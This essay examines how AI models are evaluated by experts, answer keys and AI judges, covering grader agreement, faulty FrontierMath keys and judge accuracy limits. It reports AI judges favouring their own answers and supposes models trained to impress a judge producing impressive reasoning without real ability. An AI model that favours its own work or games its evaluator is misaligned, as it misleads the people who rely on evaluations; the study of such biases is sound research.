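When no machine can check an answer, researchers usually rely on experts, an answer key written in advance, or a strong AI model. All three can reveal differences that laypeople miss, so they raise the judge ceiling. They are also sometimes wrong, and their errors matter more as models improve, because the remaining differences between models get harder to see.

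### What agreement between experts shows

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually thorough expert comparison from OpenAI. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, take a professional seven hours on average, and produce things like spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled AI and human expert work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Every model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work, although graders could save time by ranking several pieces of work at once.

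Even so, the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. To see what this might say about their accuracy, suppose that exactly one of two pieces of work is right, that nobody declares a tie, and that two graders make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 71% then implies a judge accuracy of about 82%. In the earlier example, the new model is right 90% of the time and the old one 60%. Graders this accurate would give the new model a win rate of just under 60%, compared with 65% from a perfect judge.

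The estimate assumes that graders make mistakes independently. A shared misconception would raise their agreement while lowering their accuracy. Suppose a misconception common in the profession misleads every grader on 20% of the pairs, so that they all agree on the wrong answer. An overall agreement rate of 71% would then mean that they are right on 76% of the other pairs and on only 61% of all pairs.

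The estimate could also be too low, because graders can disagree without either of them being wrong. The GDPval graders considered structure, style and format as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the finished pages raised its win rate by 5 percentage points and eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Professionals have good reason to reject a report with black squares in it, but a layperson would notice them too.

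Some agreement is also due to chance. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 practising US physicians to compare AI answers to questions that other doctors had asked at work. The physicians received questions from their own specialty and rated each pair of answers on five qualities. Those who saw the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time on every quality. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.23 to 0.38 for four qualities, but only 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer. So an agreement rate of about 75% can reflect some shared judgement or very little.

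These physicians worked much faster than the GDPval graders, with a median of 127 seconds per comparison. On accuracy and completeness, every system won more often than it lost when its answer was longer. The longer answers may have been better, but two minutes is not much time to compare two medical answers on five qualities, so the specialists may have relied partly on length, as laypeople do.

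Experts can't always explain what their judgments rest on. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, nine experts scored business proposals and wrote down their criteria. The researchers modified a small language model to imitate each expert's scores. When they gave it the expert's criteria as well as a description of the expert's background, it imitated seven of the nine less accurately. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations, and a more capable model might have made better use of them.

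*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is valid when a field has regularities to learn and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. A translator may soon hear about a mistake from a client, but a strategy consultant may never find out whether the rejected plan would have worked better. The consultant is then in much the same position as the buyer of a credence good.

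Measuring progress over several years requires the same experts to remain available. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of AI models on executives' decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes harder as researchers lose access to the original experts. If a stricter panel scores next year's model, the scores could hide a real improvement. The new panel could rescore the old answers to show the difference in strictness, but this means paying for much of the study twice.

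### Errors that experts miss

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested experts more directly by planting errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed with each. In 26 cases that the researchers later counted as valid tests, they had changed the AI's score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

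They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. Even when the planted score was four points off, the largest possible error, they objected only 55% of the time. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%).

A judge who accepts 90% of correct assessments and 56% of wrong ones would choose correctly between the two 67% of the time. But the experts rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and they agreed more with a correct score than with a planted one about 77% of the time. They noticed more than they objected to outright, so asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer may recover some differences that a yes-or-no verdict loses.

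These experts were judging another judge's scores, which is a different task from judging answers. The researchers also excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, and experts would probably have caught even fewer of those. One researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided which scores were correct, but the 77% figure hardly changed when the experts' consensus was the standard instead.

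The participants were experts in teaching, but not in every subject. One biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first phase of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The copying actually happens before meiosis begins. All 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. On this point the participants were effectively lay judges, so their approval was no evidence that the video was right.

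### Faulty answer keys

An answer key lets researchers mark thousands of answers without judging each one, but someone has to write it. If that person makes a mistake, every model's score will include it.

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one example. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours and in the hardest cases several days. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in the hardest group but only 5 of the 128 in the rest, perhaps because research-level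 problems are harder to repair.

A faulty key penalises a model for being right. Suppose the key is wrong on a share e of the problems, and a model is right on a share a. If the faults are unrelated to difficulty and the model never happens to give the key's wrong answer,

score = a(1 − e)

With e at 20%, a perfect model scores 80%, and the two models in the example score 72% and 48%. Their gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but their order stays the same. FrontierMath seems to fit this pattern. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, says the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

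Errors in an answer key do more damage when they fall on the problems where two models differ. Suppose an old and a new model both solve the 80 easy problems in a set of 100, and the new model also solves the 20 hard ones. On ten of the hard problems, whoever wrote the answer key made a tempting mistake and recorded the wrong answer. The old model makes the same mistake on those ten and fails the other ten. Both models then score 90, although the new one is right on 20 more problems. A third model that made the same ten mistakes and solved everything else would score 100, ten points more than the model that solved every problem.

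As a model improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 10% of problems, a model that is right half the time loses marks on 55% of them, and about one in eleven of those losses is undeserved. A model that is right 95% of the time loses marks on 14.5%, and about two-thirds of those losses are undeserved. This may be one reason errors in a key go uncorrected for years, since nobody has much reason to suspect the key while models fail most of the problems.

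According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrected FrontierMath shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. The faulty answer key had presumably hidden some of that ability. The AI-assisted review also suggests that models can help correct the keys used to test them, although Epoch planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. A model that shares a key author's misconception will miss the resulting error.

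Automated software tests can be faulty in the same way. A test may reject a correct program because the program formats a date differently from the test author's solution. A better programmer, human or AI, can't fix that by writing better code.

### AI judges that are no better than the model

An AI judge can agree with experts almost as often as they agree with each other and still be less accurate than they are. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with their experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Under the same assumption of independent mistakes, the grader's accuracy is about 75%, compared with 82% for the experts. Because the measured margin is proportional to how far a judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, the grader would show about a quarter less of any real difference between two models than the experts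 would. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

AI judges can still reduce the number of expert labels an evaluation needs. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that the saving can't exceed half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and an AI judge is correct about whether an answer is right 90% of the time. The judge makes ten mistakes per 100 answers, which is also the number of wrong answers. A judge that accepted every answer would be right just as often but provide no information. The most useful judge with this error rate rejects all ten wrong answers and also ten right ones. Half of its rejections are mistaken, and experts have to determine which ones.

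The number of labels required is proportional to the variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer is right. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the 80 accepted answers have no variance and the 20 rejected ones have 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each, for an average of 0.05. An evaluation that needed 1,000 labels without the judge therefore needs about 556 with it. If the model and the judge both become nearly perfect, the number approaches 500 but never drops below it.

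This calculation assumes that experts label a random sample of all the answers. They could save more by labelling only the answers the judge rejected, but then they would have to trust that the judge accepted no wrong ones.

A judge that is more accurate than the model it evaluates is far more useful. If it made only two mistakes per 100 answers, both rejections of right answers, the evaluation would need about 185 labels. AI judges therefore save the most labels on models that others have already surpassed and the fewest on the newest models, for which there may be no stronger judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* also reports that the savings in its experiments were even smaller than the theoretical maximum.

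Better statistics can still make an AI judge's results more reliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that accounts for how often the judge wrongly approves or rejects answers. The method lets these rates differ between kinds of answers, which is useful if a judge is good at spotting obvious errors but poor at spotting subtle ones. The paper criticises most existing evaluations for treating AI verdicts as the truth or relying on rough corrections.

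### Where AI judges and specialists disagree

Feng and colleagues also had three AI judges make the same comparisons as the physicians. The systems tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. Physicians rated OpenEvidence highest and GPT-5.5 lowest on all five qualities.

The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but often ranked the others differently. Four systems form six pairs, so five qualities give 30 pairs to put in order. The study reports Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged over the five qualities. These averages imply the following counts:

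| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |
| AI judges combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |

Random rankings would match the physicians on 15 pairs on average. A judge that ranked the physicians' favourite first on every quality would match them on at least 15, because each favourite wins three pairs. GPT-5.5 and the combined panel each matched them on fewer than 15, so each must have ranked a different system first on at least one quality.

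Some of these disagreements mean little. The physicians' results for Claude and Gemini on accuracy were almost identical, so a judge could reverse their order without making a clear mistake. GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers is harder to dismiss, because it was strongest on accuracy and clinical usefulness, where the physicians had ranked those answers last. The AI judges also generally reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did, so an AI judge can exaggerate an improvement that a lay judge would understate.

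OpenEvidence provided most of the questions and ran the survey that its tool won, and about half of the physicians had accounts with the company. The tool also led among physicians without accounts, though by a smaller margin. These connections make the size of the tool's lead less certain, but they don't explain why AI judges ranked the other three systems differently.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, favour their own answers. Each model answered the same 620 questions, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank from the other seven models. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22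 places on average.

In a ranking of eight, moving up one place means beating one more of the seven competitors, so the bias adds about 17 percentage points to a model's win rate when it judges itself. In the worked example, even a perfect judge measures a margin of only 15 points between the new model and the old one.

When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the preference shrank slightly, by 0.09 places. The models seem to respond to something in the answers rather than to their own names. A model may judge answers by the same beliefs it uses to write them, much as a layperson who would have recommended a low-fat diet prefers the answer that recommends one. Style may also contribute. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI judges still gave high scores to long answers that researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

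The study compared AI judges with each other, not with physicians, so it can't show whether a model overrated its own answers or the other models underrated them. It may also understate the bias, since the seven other judges always included one from the model's own family, which may have similar preferences.

AI judges can come closer to experts' judgments if developers build the experts' standards into them. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed experts about AI answers on the news, turned their reasoning into written standards, and adjusted AI judges until they reproduced the experts' labels. The judge for neutrality reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus, where 1 means flagging every relevant case and nothing else. The adjusted judges did much better than unadjusted models on source quality. But *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* found that adding experts' stated criteria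 usually made AI models worse at imitating their judgments. One difference is that Goldfarb and colleagues kept revising their standards until other experts could apply them consistently. Their company, Forum AI, builds such judges, so it has an interest in the result. The method also reproduces any misconception that the experts share.

### Earlier models as judges of later ones

A weaker AI judge can sometimes measure a stronger model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used tasks that the three best models from one six-month period had all solved. Such tasks are often too easy for scores to distinguish between models from the next six months. The researchers showed an older model two correct solutions to the same task, with their reasoning where available, and asked which came from the more capable model. They used its choices to predict how well the newer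 models would do on harder tasks.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error of these predictions was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the older ones. Simple features such as length and the number of hedging words did not predict capability significantly better than the baseline overall, so the judges were probably responding to more than the length of a solution.

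The judge could do this because both solutions were correct, so it only had to notice signs of skill. In one example, two models had to find the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model called the key fact "classic" without proving it, while the stronger one proved it. When an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, compared the solutions directly, it preferred the stronger model's whichever one it saw first. When it scored them separately, it gave both 6 out of 10.

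The method also requires calibration. The researchers already know how capable the older models are, so they can measure how strongly the judge's choices respond to a known difference. They assume that

ln(wins / losses) = k × (first model's capability − second model's capability)

and use comparisons between older models to estimate k, the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge prefers the better of two older models, one unit apart, by 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the time. If it prefers a new model to the better of those two by 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time, the new model is two further units ahead, because ln 2.25 is twice ln 1.5. The judge can miss the difference in many individual comparisons as long as it misses it at a predictable rate. This is similar to correcting a win rate for a known q, except that the older models replace the expert labels.

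The predictions didn't become noticeably worse for models far ahead of the strongest older one. This counts against a strict judge ceiling, at least over half a year and when the judge can see how a model reached its answer. The simple model has a ceiling because its judge responds only to whether answers are right, and so can't distinguish between two models that get everything right. A judge who also responds to the quality of the reasoning can still find differences between them.

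The method fails when the signs of skill change. Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems at length before answering. The average squared error was 6.20 for five of these models, compared with 0.24 for three conventional ones. Hiding the reasoning lowered the error only to 3.37. The method failed to beat the baseline on four of ten mathematics and science tests, though it did consistently well on coding and cybersecurity. The researchers could detect the failures because they had harder problems with known answers, which wouldn't be available for models too capable for any existing test to measure.

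A judge who can tell which model is more capable still may not know whether a particular answer is right, because stronger models also make mistakes. If developers trained models to impress such a judge, the models could learn to produce impressive reasoning without the ability that used to come with it.

### Research without an answer key

A new theorem has no answer key. Software can verify much of a formal proof, but an expert has to check all of a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. The errors in FrontierMath show how hard such checking is, even for problems that specialists wrote and vetted.

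AI could increase the number of proofs much faster than the number of people who can check them. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the increase may come from authors being more open about using AI, and the figures don't show whether these papers contain more errors than others.

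Checking a sample only partly solves the problem. Suppose an AI system produces 500 proofs, and experts read 50 chosen at random and find no mistakes. If 30 of the 500 were wrong, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 4% of the time. The experts can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 30 are wrong, but they don't know whether any particular unread proof is correct, so a mathematician who wants to build on one still has to check it. If the experts had read the most interesting proofs instead of a random sample, they could conclude less about the rest.

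The same shortage of readers affects comparisons between models. One model might produce 500 correct proofs, and another 400 correct proofs and 100 convincing but wrong ones. Until someone finds the mistakes, both models will appear to have proved 500 theorems.
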